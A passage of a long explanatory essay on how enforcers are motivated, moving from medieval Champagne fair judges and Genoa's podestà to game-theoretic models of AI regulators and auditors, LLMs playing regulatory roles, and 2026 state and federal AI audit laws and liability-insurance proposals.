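Becker and Stigler's rule shows when the judge's future fees would outweigh such a bribe. Suppose he answers 200 queries at each fair for a fee of 10, and values each fair's fees three quarters as much as those of the fair before. His future fees are then worth 2,000 × 3 = 6,000. If merchants would desert him once they learned of a false report, he should refuse a bribe of 100 if the chance of discovery is at least 100/6,000, or one in sixty. But the merchant who relied on the report cannot tell that it was false unless he meets an earlier victim of the same cheat, and in the model the victims never meet.

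### Public courts at the fairs

Historians object that the judges of Champagne did have police. *What lessons for economic development can we draw from the Champagne fairs?* (Edwards and Ogilvie, 2011) finds that public institutions enforced contracts there. The counts of Champagne ran four levels of courts. By the 1170s they had also appointed fair-wardens, who later held a court throughout each fair. By the 1260s the wardens could confiscate goods, impose fines and jail offenders. Merchants could also use town courts and, at certain times, church courts. One priory had jurisdiction over the town of Provins for the first seven days of the town's autumn fair, and the priory's court was so popular that it customarily sat until midnight on the last day.

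The counts had good reason to enforce contracts, because the fairs brought them large revenues. After a nobleman robbed some moneychangers on their way to Provins in 1148, Count Thibault II complained to the regent of France that such an injury tended "to nothing less than the ruin of my fairs". The town courts also had reason to satisfy merchants, because court fees were the towns' only regular revenue. Milgrom and colleagues were therefore right to expect enforcers to value future business, even though these enforcers were public officials.

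Exclusion from future fairs, the punishment in the model, also appears in the records. In 1242–43, after Piacenzans had kidnapped and robbed Italian merchants travelling to Champagne, the count threatened to ban all merchants from Piacenza unless the victims received compensation. But the threat came from a ruler, and it applied to a whole city's merchants, most of whom had done nothing wrong.

Edwards and Ogilvie attribute the fairs' decline to public authorities too. The French crown took over the county in 1285, and its kings abandoned the counts' policy of treating all merchants alike. Tax revenue from five of the six fairs fell from 8,383 livres in 1296 to 3,320 in 1298–99 and 1,760 around 1310. A king with a whole country to tax may have cared less about the fairs than a count did, though the tax figures don't establish his motives.

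Kadens (2004), in *Order within Law, Variety within Custom*, argued that merchants' customs depended on police power and might not have regulated trade without it. Her later article, *The Medieval Law Merchant*, disputes the broader claim that merchants created a uniform commercial law for Europe without the state. She argues that merchants had little need for a special law, partly because local governments protected their legal rights. Dyble (2025), in *The Twentieth-Century Origins of the Medieval Lex Mercatoria Thesis*, reports that archival research has so far produced virtually no evidence of a universal merchant custom. This lack of evidence weakens the model less than the evidence of public courts in Champagne does, because the model requires only one judge at one fair.

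Milgrom and colleagues had anticipated part of the criticism. They called their model a "stylization" that was not set in any particular place or time, and they accepted that the judge might be a local official appointed by the lord of the fair. They also mentioned that the fairs jailed merchants caught cheating. Their central claim was that institutions sometimes make reputations more effective by spreading information, and the historians' evidence does not refute it. But they wrote that merchants had developed their law "without the benefit of state enforcement of contracts", and for Champagne that appears to be wrong.

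### Genoa's hired outsider

Genoa is a harder case because its clans had armies and no count ruled them. *Building a State* (Greif 2006) describes how two clans, the Manecianos and the Carmadinos, dominated the city in the twelfth century. Elected consuls governed but could not compel either clan to obey. Each clan kept enough fighters to make an attack by the other unprofitable.

Greif argues that this kind of peace held back the city's trade. Genoese merchants needed privileges in foreign ports, such as lower customs duties, and the clans had to cooperate to win them. But every new privilege made control of Genoa more valuable, so each clan would have had to spend more on defence. Pisa, which was dominated by a single clan, had at most 60% of Genoa's population but had won privileges in many more ports by 1154.

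The clans began to cooperate in 1154, when the German emperor Frederick Barbarossa threatened Genoa. The threat receded in 1164, and the clans went to war for control of a city that had become much richer. They were fighting again in 1194, when Emperor Henry VI demanded Genoese ships for an attack on Sicily. His agent proposed that the city accept a *podestà*, an outsider who would serve as its governor, judge and military commander. Both clans joined the campaign under this arrangement. The first podestà died during the campaign, and the Genoese chose his successor without consulting the emperor.

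A podestà usually served for one year and brought his own soldiers and judges. Even a small force could keep the peace between two clans. Suppose that one clan has 300 fighters, the other has 250 and the podestà has 100, and that the larger side always wins. The stronger clan would attack if he were absent, but his soldiers bring the weaker side to 350, which deters it. Either clan could defeat him, so he cannot seize the city, and the clans can remove him if he abuses his office, just as Myerson's strong court can depose its leader. This requires his force to be larger than the gap between the clans, which is 50 here, but smaller than the weaker clan.

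The stronger clan might offer him a fortune to change sides, but after the victory it could refuse to pay, because it would have 300 fighters against his 100. The most he could get is what the clan would pay to avoid a fight.

In Greif's full model, battles are uncertain. Suppose the podestà's wage is 40, a battle costs him 10, and he and the clan under attack win 70% of the time. Defending that clan is worth 0.7 × 40 − 10 = 18 to him. Suppose control of the city would be worth 200 to him, but he would have only a 10% chance of taking it from the victorious clan. He could then get at most 0.1 × 200 − 10 = 10 by helping the attacker, so he defends. If his chance of beating the victor were 25%, he could demand 0.25 × 200 − 10 = 40, which is more than the 30 he could earn as a defender even if victory were certain. A stronger podestà would therefore be more likely to betray the clan under attack.

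The podestà helps the clan under attack only if it fights too, because he would probably lose without it. This gives the clan a reason to fight. He also prefers that neither clan win, because he is paid only if no clan controls the city when his term ends. Keeping the clans about equally strong makes it more likely that he will be paid without having to fight.

Genoa's rules tried to stop the clans from making a bribe credible in other ways, such as through a marriage or a joint business. A council whose members represented different districts chose the podestà. He and his close relatives could not marry, buy property or trade, or even socialise with the Genoese. Until the city built him a residence, he moved between districts to avoid growing close to any district's dominant clan. After his term he had to leave and stay away for several years.

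Before leaving Genoa, the podestà had to wait fifteen days while auditors examined his conduct and fined him for any violations. The Genoese could have used the audit to cheat him of his pay, as Myerson's ruler was tempted to do to his governors. Greif thinks the need to hire good candidates in future deterred them. Genoa recruited from only a few cities, and each candidate's contract was read aloud in his home city. A podestà also had a reputation to protect, because many other cities might hire him.

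Historians have explained the podestà's success in other ways. Vito Vitale saw him as a professional administrator who ended the competition for consular posts. Vitale thought the gains from cooperation kept the peace, but Greif replies that these gains had not prevented war under the consuls. Jacques Heers thought the podestà imposed peace by force, but Greif asks why such a powerful man did not make himself dictator. Greif's own account meets both objections, but it depends on the relative strength of three forces, and his evidence for the size of the podestà's force is mainly Vitale's judgment that it was neither negligible nor considerable.

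### A balance that kept the clans armed

Genoa's podestà system lasted from 1194 to 1339, although the city experimented with stronger military rulers after 1311. Genoa defeated Pisa and almost defeated Venice, and by 1314 its trade was worth more than 46 times what it had been in 1160. Greif credits the podestà with much of this growth. But the value of long-distance trade had already been rising by 3% a year before 1191, and this rate at least doubled in the following decades.

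Each clan knew it would be in danger if it fell far behind the other, so both kept recruiting fighters and fortifying their houses. In the example, if the weaker clan shrank from 250 fighters to 150, the podestà's 100 could no longer save it. As the city grew richer, control of it became more valuable, but the punishment for a failed attack did not increase as much.

The podestà also could not end the clans' feuds, which were so violent that some clans asked the pope for permission to build private churches. Families outside the old clans grew rich from trade and formed their own armed factions, which made the balance harder to maintain. By 1339 it had broken down, and Genoa suffered thirty-nine revolts and civil wars over the next two centuries.

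The podestà was paid to keep the clans balanced during his year in office. He gained nothing by disarming them, and if he had succeeded, the city might no longer have needed him.

### What a modelled history can establish

A model can show that an arrangement could have been an equilibrium, but this may be true of several arrangements. A judge who lived on fees could have kept merchants honest, and so could a count who lived on taxes from the fairs. Determining which of them did so in Champagne requires historical records, and these suggest it was the count. Dyble cites the legal scholar Ralf Michaels, who thinks that believers in a medieval law merchant use the past as a thought experiment about law without a state.

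Greif tests his account of the consuls against Genoa's history. If fear of each other had kept the clans from seeking privileges, an outside threat should have led them to seek more. That threat came in 1154, when Barbarossa crossed the Alps. Members of both clans served together as consuls that year for the first time in forty-nine years, and by 1162 Genoa had privileges in all the main trading centres of the Mediterranean. This supports his account, although he built the model to fit the same history. He has no comparable test for the podestà, such as a record of the office failing whenever one clan became far stronger than the other.

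The long life of the office of podestà also does not prove that its incentives sustained it. Pisa's first podestà, appointed in 1190, four years before Genoa's, was a count who served on behalf of the emperor. The city's dominant clan had taken control of the office by 1199 and kept it until a war in 1237. Pisa thus had a podestà for decades without using the office to balance rival clans.

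## Models and simulations of AI regulators as players

Greif could compare his model with more than a century of Genoa's history. The oversight of AI developers has hardly any history yet, so researchers rely more on models and simulations. In many of these, the regulator is part of the rules, like the clerk who delivers the fuel Alice and Bob have chosen. In a smaller group, the regulator has its own payoff and may prefer not to enforce anything.

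### Users, developers and regulators

Alalawi, Bova and colleagues (2024), in *Trust AI Regulation?*, model three populations. Users either trust an AI system and adopt it or don't use it. Developers either follow the safety rules or ignore them. Regulators are either strict, meaning they spend resources to check developers and punish offenders, or lenient. Each encounter involves one member of each population. The table gives the payoffs in the main simulations.

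| Event | Payoff |
|---|---|
| A user adopts a safe system | User +4, developer +4, regulator +4 |
| A user adopts an unsafe system | The same, but the user gains less than 4 or is harmed |
| A developer follows the rules | Developer −0.5 |
| A regulator is strict | Regulator −0.5 or −5 |
| A strict regulator punishes a developer whose unsafe system a user has adopted | Developer −1.5, regulator −0.5 |

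Strategies spread by imitation, so regulators don't have to understand the whole game. A regulator compares its payoff with that of another, randomly chosen regulator and copies the other's strategy with probability 1/(1 + e^(−β × gap)). The gap is how much more the other earns, and β, here 0.1, measures how strongly payoffs influence imitation. If the other earns 3.5 more, the regulator copies it about 59% of the time. Occasionally a regulator tries a strategy at random.

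If a share *x* of users trust the system and a share *y* of developers are safe, a strict regulator's payoff minus a lenient one's is

−*c* − *x*(1 − *y*)*v*,

where *c* is the cost of being strict and *v* the cost of punishing. This is always negative, however heavily the regulator fines developers. Regulators therefore become lenient and developers become unsafe. Users still adopt the system if even an unsafe one benefits them, and otherwise stay away. The regulators' income from adoption doesn't help, because lenient regulators receive it too.

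One remedy is for the government to reward regulators for catching unsafe developers. Suppose strictness costs 0.5, each catch earns the regulator 1.5 more than the punishment costs it, and all users trust the system. A regulator then gains from being strict only while more than a third of developers are unsafe. Developers follow the rules only while more than a third of regulators are strict. Alalawi and colleagues found that the two populations cycle. When regulators are strict, developers become safe. Regulators then catch too few offenders to cover the cost of strictness, so they become lenient, and developers become unsafe again.

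A heavier fine would not make developers safer on average. If the fine doubled from 1.5 to 3, developers would follow the rules as long as at least a sixth of regulators were strict, but regulators would still stop being strict once two thirds of developers were safe. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) finds the same "paradox of penalties" in a game between a solver and its auditor. A larger penalty for the solver makes the auditor check less often, and the solver's behaviour in equilibrium depends only on the auditor's payoffs.

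The second remedy relies on users who know each regulator's record and adopt a system only if its regulator is strict. With a reward of *r* for each catch and a benefit *b* from adoption, a strict regulator's advantage becomes

−*c* + *bx* + (*r* − *v*)*x*(1 − *y*).

When all developers are safe, the last term is zero, and strictness persists if *c* is less than *bx*. Since *b* is 4, strictness persists at a cost of 0.5 if more than an eighth of users adopt on these terms. At a cost of 5, it fails even if all users do. The simulations gave the same results. At the higher cost, informed users could be worse off, because they refused unsafe systems that would still have benefited them.

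The users in this model threaten to withhold something the regulator needs, as Acemoglu and Wolitzky's villagers do, so their threat would not work on an agency with a fixed budget. Users also see the regulator's true record without effort or expense, although a lenient regulator would have a strong incentive to falsify it.

### Language models in the same roles

Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?*, gave these payoffs to language models. In each game, three copies of either GPT-4o or Mistral Large played the user, the developer and the regulator without communicating. The researchers varied how much payoff the regulator lost by being strict, the reward for catching unsafe AI, the harm from unsafe AI, and whether users could respond to the regulator's record. Some games lasted one round and others ten.

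In one-round games with informed users, GPT-4o mostly produced trust, safe development and strict regulation, whether the cost of strict regulation was 0.5 or 5. Mistral Large mostly produced distrust, unsafe development and lenient regulation at both costs. In theory this cost decides the outcome, but neither model's choices changed much with it, so each matched the theory at one cost and contradicted it at the other. When users could not respond to the record, GPT-4o's regulators were strict more often than the theory predicts, and its users usually chose distrust.

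Over ten rounds, the developers and regulators played by GPT-4o cooperated at first and then became less cooperative, while cooperation among the players run by Mistral Large fell at first and then recovered. In another test, the researchers gave one player at a time a personality, such as a strict regulator or a risk-taking user. With either model, most of these games ended in distrust and rule-breaking.

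Buscemi and colleagues hypothesize that the models repeat attitudes from their training data. Replacing one model with another can reverse the result, so such simulations are poor evidence about human regulators. The results also don't refute Alalawi and colleagues, whose theory describes populations that gradually copy successful strategies, whereas a language model in a one-round game reads the payoffs once and answers. Both models date from 2024, and newer ones may play differently. Buscemi and colleagues also warn against automating the regulation of AI. An agency that let a language model decide when to enforce a rule might get a different policy from each supplier's model.

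### Paying for catches or for vigilance

Rewarding regulators for catching violators fails because a regulator that deters every violation has nobody to catch and earns no reward. In *Both eyes open*, Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023) look for a better way to pay regulators. They study private regulators that the government licenses and AI companies must hire. The later journal version (Bova et al., 2024) calls them auditors.

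A private regulator can be high-quality, which costs it 1 and gives it a 60% chance of catching an unsafe company, or low-quality, which costs nothing and catches none. Companies see the regulator's quality before they decide whether to be safe. The government cannot see it, so it can base payment only on results. Suppose the government has 1.2 to spend per company. It could pay a flat fee whatever the regulator finds, or a bounty only for catching an unsafe company. Bova and colleagues recommend "vigilant incentives", which pay the regulator unless it has missed an unsafe company. Each cell gives the payoff of a high-quality regulator, then that of a low-quality one.

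| Companies' behaviour | Flat fee | Bounty | Vigilant incentive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | 0.2, 1.2 | −1, 0 | 0.2, 1.2 |
| Always unsafe | 0.2, 1.2 | −0.28, 0 | −0.57, 0 |
| Safe only under a high-quality regulator | 0.2, 1.2 | −1, 0 | **0.2, 0** |

High quality pays better only in the bottom right cell. Under the flat fee, low quality always pays 1 more because it avoids the cost of checking. A bounty of 1.2 is too small to cover that cost even when every company is unsafe. A bounty of 2 would cover it at first, but once the companies noticed the regulator's quality and became safe, the regulator would lose 1 per company. Bova and colleagues add that a bounty tempts regulators to invent or exaggerate violations. The vigilant incentive pays regulators for deterrence even when there are no violations to find.

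But it has a weakness in the top row. If companies are safe out of habit, a low-quality regulator keeps the full payment and saves the cost of checking. In the simulations, this sometimes made regulators complacent, and unsafe companies returned. The supervisor of an honest sprinkler inspector had the same reason not to open the files. A secret test like Rahman's, in which the government submits a system with a known fault, could make low quality costly even in years when companies are safe.

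The vigilant incentive also requires the government to discover what the regulators missed, and the payoffs above assume that it always does. If it discovers a missed violation with probability *q*, a regulator does better by choosing high quality only if *q* times the payment is more than 1. With a 20% chance of discovery, the payment has to exceed 5, as in Becker and Stigler's rule. Bova and colleagues accept that the government must be able to monitor AI companies itself, but they give it no payoff and assume it will do its job, so the regress of guardians ends with the government.

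They make a similar assumption when they compare private regulators with direct government regulation, because the government regulator in their model is always high-quality and can't choose otherwise. In their simulations, it deters more unsafe development but also slows down companies whose risks are worth taking. Because its quality is fixed, the comparison can't show how a government inspector would behave if he too could save effort by not checking.

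### Auditors who choose how hard to look

Lin, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Governing AI Forgetting*, let a single auditor decide how much to inspect. Privacy laws can require an AI company to delete a person's data, but a model trained on the data still carries its influence. The company chooses how much influence, ε, to leave in the model, because removing more makes the model less accurate. The auditor chooses a number of inspections, *m*, and detects a violation with probability 1 − e^(−*m*ε). If the fine is *p* and each inspection costs *k*, her best choice is

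*m* = (1/ε) ln(*p*ε/*k*) if ε is greater than *k*/*p*, and otherwise zero.

Suppose the fine is 100 and an inspection costs 10. If ε is 0.1, the auditor doesn't inspect at all. If it is 0.5, she makes 3.2 inspections on average and has an 80% chance of finding the violation. If it is 2, she makes only 1.5 on average and has a 95% chance. The number of inspections can therefore fall because violations have become easier to find, even if companies are no more compliant.

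The auditor's payoff includes both concern for privacy and revenue from fines. When inspections are secret, her concern for privacy does not affect how often she inspects, because the company cannot see the number of inspections and so will not delete more data in response to an extra one. If she commits to a number of inspections and announces it, the company can respond, so her concern for privacy affects the number she chooses. Lin and colleagues find that announced auditing is more cost-effective.

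She should still not announce what she will inspect, as the leak to KPMG showed. Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *A benchmark for strategic auditee gaming under continuous compliance monitoring*, simulated a company that reported honestly on the dates when it expected an audit and shaded its figures on the others. The audits found nothing when the company knew the dates, but the company lost this advantage when the dates were random and secret. The simulated auditors follow fixed policies and have no payoffs, so the benchmark can show what a company is able to hide but doesn't test whether an auditor would choose to look for it.

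*Sealing the Audit-Runtime Gap for LLM Skills* (2026) proposes a committee of auditors to check add-on "skills" for language models. Each auditor can vote truthfully or take a bribe to vote falsely. Truthful voting is stable in the one-round game because the paper sets the penalty for a false vote above the reward for a true one, and that reward above the bribe. The result would not hold if a developer could offer a larger bribe.

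Other recent models involve checking but do not make the regulator a player. In *Trust or Check?* (2026), users choose how often to monitor developers, and companies shift more risk onto users who stop monitoring. In *The Two Genie Game*, Lewis-Sandy (2026) studies competition between an AI system that seeks approval and one that audits itself, but keeps the audit rules fixed.

### When there are few developers and few auditors

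Alalawi and colleagues' main simulations use 100 users, 100 developers and 100 regulators, and Bova and colleagues use 50 companies and 50 regulators. Real numbers may be much smaller. Connecticut's pilot scheme, for example, lets the state approve at most five verification organisations, according to LawAI's *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*.

Alalawi and colleagues' formulas show why the number of regulators matters. Suppose all users are informed, all developers are safe, and strict regulators earn 3.5 more than a lenient one. If one of 100 regulators becomes lenient by accident, the chance that leniency spreads to all of them is less than one in a trillion. With only five regulators, it is about 9%, because a few chance imitations are enough. Payoffs guide each decision only weakly, but this is hard to see in a large population, where leniency needs many such imitations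 to spread.

Imitation may also be the wrong description of how a small group behaves. Bova and colleagues concede that large companies may plan ahead instead of copying their peers. Five auditors can watch each other directly, agree on prices or settle on a common low standard. Each also depends more on any one client. An auditor with four equal clients loses 25% of its income if one leaves, compared with 2% for an auditor with fifty.

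Bova and colleagues argue that a company would find it hard to collude with most of a large and varied set of regulators. This is much less reassuring when there are only five regulators. The paper doesn't model collusion, but its payoffs could make collusion tempting. A company gains 100 per period from reaching the market first, while the government pays the regulator 1.2. If these payoffs are in the same units, the company could outbid the government with a small fraction of its gain.

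The players in these models also cannot change the rules. A developer can break a rule and risk a fine, but it cannot lobby for repeal, move to another country or refuse to pay. In Hurwicz's terms, these are legal games with a few illegal moves added, and they leave out much of the true game. Suppose a safety rule costs the industry $100 million a year, and a campaign to repeal it costs $20 million. With a hundred equal developers, each would save $1 million a year from repeal, so none would pay for the campaign alone. With four, each would save $25 million a year, so any of them would. A developer is therefore more likely to find it worthwhile to campaign against a rule when there are fewer developers.

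The assumed payoffs are also doubtful, whatever the number of players. Nobody has measured whether strictness lowers a real AI regulator's payoff by an eighth of what it gains from adoption or by more than the whole gain. The models are more useful for showing which quantities matter than for predicting whether regulation will work.

The models of informed users and vigilant incentives also rely on someone noticing unsafe systems. In Burnat and Davidson (2026), *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance*, the company that sells an AI system chooses how easy the system is to audit, and enforcement depends on evidence that others can verify. The seller may therefore meet the visible requirements but do too little about the harm. Users also have little reason to react if an unsafe system serves them well and harms someone else.

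Having only a few auditors could make this problem easier in one respect, because the public can follow five records more closely than a hundred, just as Japanese villagers could judge a few forest detectives. But the worst accidents should be rare even if nobody checks for them, so when an auditor's clients have never caused a disaster, users who know its whole record still cannot tell whether it was diligent or lucky.

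## Outside auditors of AI developers and what they are rewarded for

Outsiders can rarely tell diligent auditors from lucky ones, so it matters what an auditor gains or loses by looking carefully. In July 2026, Illinois adopted the first American law that requires large AI developers to undergo outside audits, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The developers will choose their own auditors.

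### Audits in Illinois

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) applies its audit rule to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. From 2028, each company must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and hire a third party every year to audit its compliance. A risk counts as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion of damage. The governor signed the Act on 6 July 2026, and it takes effect in January 2027, but many of its main duties begin a year later (Greenberg Traurig, *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, 2026).

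Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the result of the audit. A developer can't offer a bonus for a clean report, but it can hire a different auditor the next year. Suppose an audit firm earns $2 million a year in profit from a developer and could keep the contract for ten years by being lenient. A harsh report in the first year would put the remaining $18 million at risk, even if the developer had paid the first year's fee in full.

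The Act sets no penalty for an auditor who approves a company that should have failed, although other laws may apply to one who lies. Its main fines are for developers, and are capped at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Only the state's attorney general can sue for them. Such low fines also limit what a lenient report is worth to a developer. A developer that feared only a first fine would pay at most $1 million to avoid it, but bad publicity could cost it far more.

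The auditor has a right to all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit. To protect its secrets, the developer may require the auditor to read these materials on its premises and may forbid copying or taking notes. The auditor delivers the report to the developer, which has thirty days to publish a redacted copy and send one to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. The developer may redact the report even when officials ask for it, so the people best placed to notice a careless auditor learn about the audit from the company that was audited.

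An honest auditor could also approve a dangerous developer. In Gujarat, the state set the pollution limits, but in Illinois the developer writes its own safety plan. The auditor checks mainly whether the developer has covered the required topics and kept to the plan. If the plan is weak and the developer follows it, the auditor can truthfully report that the developer complies.

Illinois could have kept the auditor's income from depending on the developer's goodwill. Through compulsory fees, the Act already makes developers share the state's cost of administering it. The state could use a similar levy to pay auditors whom it assigned at random, as the researchers did in Gujarat.

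### California's registry and the federal bill

California has taken almost the opposite approach, regulating auditors without requiring anyone to hire them. Its governor signed two laws on 9 September 2026. The first, *SB 813* (GovBuddy, 2026), gives a state agency until 2028 to decide which auditors qualify as independent verification organisations. The company being assessed may pay such an organisation at market rates, but again the payment may not depend on the result. The agency must also set up procedures for withdrawing an organisation's status for reasons such as a conflict of interest or a misleading report. If someone sues a developer over harm from its AI system, an audit that follows the state's standards is relevant evidence but does not settle the case.

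The second law, summarised in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), creates a public register of AI auditors. Anyone can report a registered auditor for misconduct, and the agency can remove the auditor from the register and refer them to the attorney general. From 2029, only registered auditors may sell audits of compliance with California's AI rules, so a dishonest auditor risks losing that work.

Before passing the law, legislators weakened one of its safeguards. An earlier version barred auditors from taking a job with a client for twelve months after an audit. The final version bars them from seeking or accepting such a job only while they are taking part in the audit, so an auditor could sign a lenient report and then immediately ask the client for work. The law also forbids relationships that would reasonably be expected to impair an auditor's independence, but an unspoken hope of employment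 is hard to prove. The leak of inspection lists to KPMG shows how much an inspected firm can gain from such a hope.

California had considered compulsory audits several times. California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) lists earlier AI bills that lost their audit requirements in the legislature. Business groups had complained that AI auditing was "virtually non-existent" as a profession and lacked common standards. The complaint was partly valid, but few people will train as auditors before anyone has to hire them. Illinois has started by creating that demand, while California has started by setting rules for the profession.

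A bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, would do both. It entered the House in July 2026 with support from both parties, according to *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, an essay by the law professor Gabriel Weil that AI Frontiers published that month. The bill would make the largest developers hire federally licensed verification organisations. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection describes an earlier discussion draft, under which a developer would hire one of these organisations twice a year and give it unredacted records and access to staff. The organisation would judge whether the developer's safety plan was adequate and whether the developer followed it. A federal centre would receive the results, refer suspected violations to the Attorney General, and suspend or revoke the licences of organisations that broke the rules.

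The same committee analysis describes terms that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, proposed in June 2026 for a law. The table compares the four arrangements, with details of the federal bill taken from the discussion draft.

| | Illinois SB 315 | California SB 813 and AB 1405 | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Law; audits from 2028 | Law; criteria due by 2028, register by 2029 | Bill, introduced July 2026 | Company proposal |
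| Who picks the auditor | Developer | Developer, if it wants an audit | Developer, from licensed organisations | Developer |
| Who pays | Developer | Developer | Developer | Government or pooled funds suggested |
| Access | Necessary materials, under the developer's security rules | No general right in SB 813 | Unredacted materials, records and staff | Unredacted risk report, best models, answers to questions |
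| Cost of a harsh finding to the auditor | May lose the client | May lose the client | May lose the client | May lose the client; less serious with pooled funds |
| Cost of a lenient finding | No penalty in the Act | May lose status or registration | May lose licence | Depends on future licensing |
| Who checks the auditor | No dedicated body | State agency | Federal centre | Undecided |

### Competing verifiers or lenient referees

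Gillian Hadfield, a professor at Johns Hopkins University, developed the idea behind licensed verification organisations. She argues for it with Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, the non-profit that sponsored SB 813 and drafted model legislation for other states. They therefore have a stake in these laws. Their paper *What Markets Can and Can't Do for AI Governance* argues that governments lack the technical knowledge to keep up with AI, while companies lack the democratic authority to decide which risks everyone else should bear. It therefore proposes that a government decide what outcomes it wants, such as a maximum level of biological risk, and license several private organisations to test for them. These organisations would compete to design better tests. The government could revoke a licence if an organisation lost its independence or its methods became obsolete.

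Hadfield and Freedman compare this with American stockbroking, where a private body supervised by the Securities and Exchange Commission regulates thousands of firms. They expect developers to want verification even where no law requires it, because it could help them in court, lower their insurance premiums and qualify them for government contracts.

Weil, who teaches at the University of Houston, objects that competition will favour lenient verifiers. Before the 2008 financial crisis, companies that issued securities could shop among credit-rating agencies for the most generous rating, and the agencies lowered their standards to win business. A developer choosing among verifiers can likewise look for the least strict one.

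The value of a certificate in court can make this worse. Suppose a certificate saves a developer $25 million in expected damages. A strict verifier requires safety work that costs $20 million more than it saves in accidents, while a lenient verifier requires nothing. The developer gains $5 million with the strict verifier and $25 million with the lenient one. It will choose the strict verifier only if judges trust the lenient certificate so little that it saves less than $5 million.

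California's rule lets courts make that distinction, if they can tell the two verifiers apart. An Ohio bill would make this harder. As Hadfield and Freedman describe the bill, a developer that submitted to any licensed verifier would be presumed to have taken reasonable care, and the person suing would have to overcome that presumption.

Hadfield and Freedman rely on the threat of revocation to keep verifiers strict. Weil replies that a government can use this threat well only if it employs people who can second-guess the verifiers' technical judgments and resist pressure from powerful companies. A government with such people would need private verifiers less. This difficulty is serious, but checking a sample of someone's work, as the colleges in Gujarat did, takes fewer experts than doing all of it. A government could also give two organisations the same AI system and investigate when their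 findings differed, although two lenient organisations would agree.

### Putting an insurer's money at risk

Weil would instead make developers buy liability insurance and let the insurers act as verifiers. An insurer that underestimates a developer's risk has to pay the resulting claims, and one that overestimates it loses the client to a competitor. The insurer could hire independent specialists to examine the developer, and they would answer to a company that loses money when they are wrong. The government would set the minimum coverage and check that insurers could pay claims, which it can do without judging the safety of any AI system.

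Weil draws on the history of Underwriters Laboratories, which certifies the safety of electrical goods and other products. It began in 1894 with the support of fire insurers, who paid when faulty wiring burned down a building. Manufacturers now pay for its tests, as AI developers would pay verifiers. Weil thinks this arrangement still works because a faulty kettle would usually hurt the person who bought it, so buyers want a certificate they can trust. Users of an AI system may have less reason to want one, because the system could serve them well while attacking a stranger's computers.

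Hadfield and Freedman reply that insurers need clear liability rules before they can price AI risks. Their later article, *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework* (Freedman and Hadfield, 2026), adds that insurers have no trusted outside source of information about catastrophic risks, and that verification organisations could provide this information. Weil answers that insurers have often started without a record of losses. They did so with satellite launches and nuclear reactors, and the insurer Munich Re has covered the performance of AI models since 2018. Insurers can charge more when they are unsure, which gives developers a reason to make their systems easier to examine.

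The two proposals are compatible, because an insurer could hire a licensed verifier. The main difference would then be that the verifier worked for the insurer instead of the developer. Gujarat's experience suggests this could matter a great deal.

But many years may pass before an insurer's mistakes cost it money. Suppose a developer has a 1% chance each year of causing $2 billion of damage, so a policy should cost at least $20 million. An insurer that charges $10 million will take the client from a more careful competitor and show a profit in 99 years out of 100. The manager who set the price may collect his bonuses and retire before a claim arrives. Weil accepts that insurers need adequate capital and good rules to do this job well. A regulator checking whether an insurer has enough capital must also assess the risk, so the government may need more expertise than he suggests.

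### Losses that no insurer can pay

The problem is worse when a loss could exceed everything the insurer owns. Suppose a developer has a 1% chance each year of causing a $1 billion accident and a 0.1% chance of causing a $100 billion catastrophe, while its insurer can pay at most $5 billion.

| Expected loss per year | To everyone | To the insurer |
|---|---|---|
| Accident | $10 million | $10 million |
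| Catastrophe | $100 million | $5 million |

A safety measure that costs $10 million and halves the chance of the catastrophe would save $50 million in expected harm. It would save the insurer only $2.5 million, so the insurer has no financial reason to demand it. Weil acknowledges that for the most extreme risks, insurers would have no more at stake than a paid auditor. In this example the insurer would still lose $5 billion, but its loss would be the same whether the catastrophe cost $5 billion or $100 billion.

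He offers several partial remedies. Measures that prevent ordinary accidents, such as better containment during tests, also reduce the risk of a catastrophe. If the $10 million measure also halved the chance of the smaller accident, it would save the insurer another $5 million, for a total of $7.5 million, which is still less than the measure costs.

Another remedy would require all developers to help pay for a catastrophe caused by any one of them, as American law already requires of nuclear reactor operators. With five developers, each liable for up to $10 billion, the measure would be worth $5 million to each of the other four, or $20 million in total, but none would pay its $10 million cost alone. The developers would also have to guard one another, as in Hurwicz's circle of guards. To know whether a rival had taken the measure, they would need to see inside its laboratory, where it has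 trade secrets to protect.

Weil also suggests that the government could cover part of the largest losses, as it does for terrorism. Victims would then receive more, but this would not by itself give the developer or insurer more reason to prevent a catastrophe.

His most promising idea is to punish near misses, dangerous failures that happened to do little harm, with damages based on the catastrophe they could have caused. In the example, the catastrophe costs $100 million a year on average. If near misses occur in 2% of years, damages of $5 billion for each would make the developer bear that cost in advance, while it still exists and can pay. But if only half of near misses come to light, the damages have to be $10 billion each, and the developer has a strong reason to hide near misses.

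Weil would make insurers publish their risk assessments, hold them liable for false ones, and keep public oversight of the risks that premiums do not reflect. Somebody in government would then have to judge assessments of the most extreme risks, which would take much the same expertise that Weil doubts governments could use to supervise verifiers.

### Public testers and evaluators who need access

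A government could also do the most sensitive testing itself. In *Public vs Private Bodies*, Stein, Gandhi and colleagues compared nine auditing systems in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. They found that public bodies were more involved where risks were severe, claims were costly to verify and the information was sensitive. In cybersecurity audits of American nuclear plants, for example, public bodies help collect the evidence, judge it, and check the auditors.

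Stein and colleagues recommend that public bodies take part directly in safety-critical tests of AI models, especially those that require access to a model's internal workings. Private firms could audit a company's management and security, or test a model from the outside, under public supervision. Under this division of work, Illinois has given private auditors a suitable job but has not provided for the public testing that should accompany it. Stein and colleagues estimate that a large jurisdiction might need hundreds of staff. They described how existing systems divide the work but did not measure which systems prevented more harm, so their evidence supports the recommendation only indirectly.

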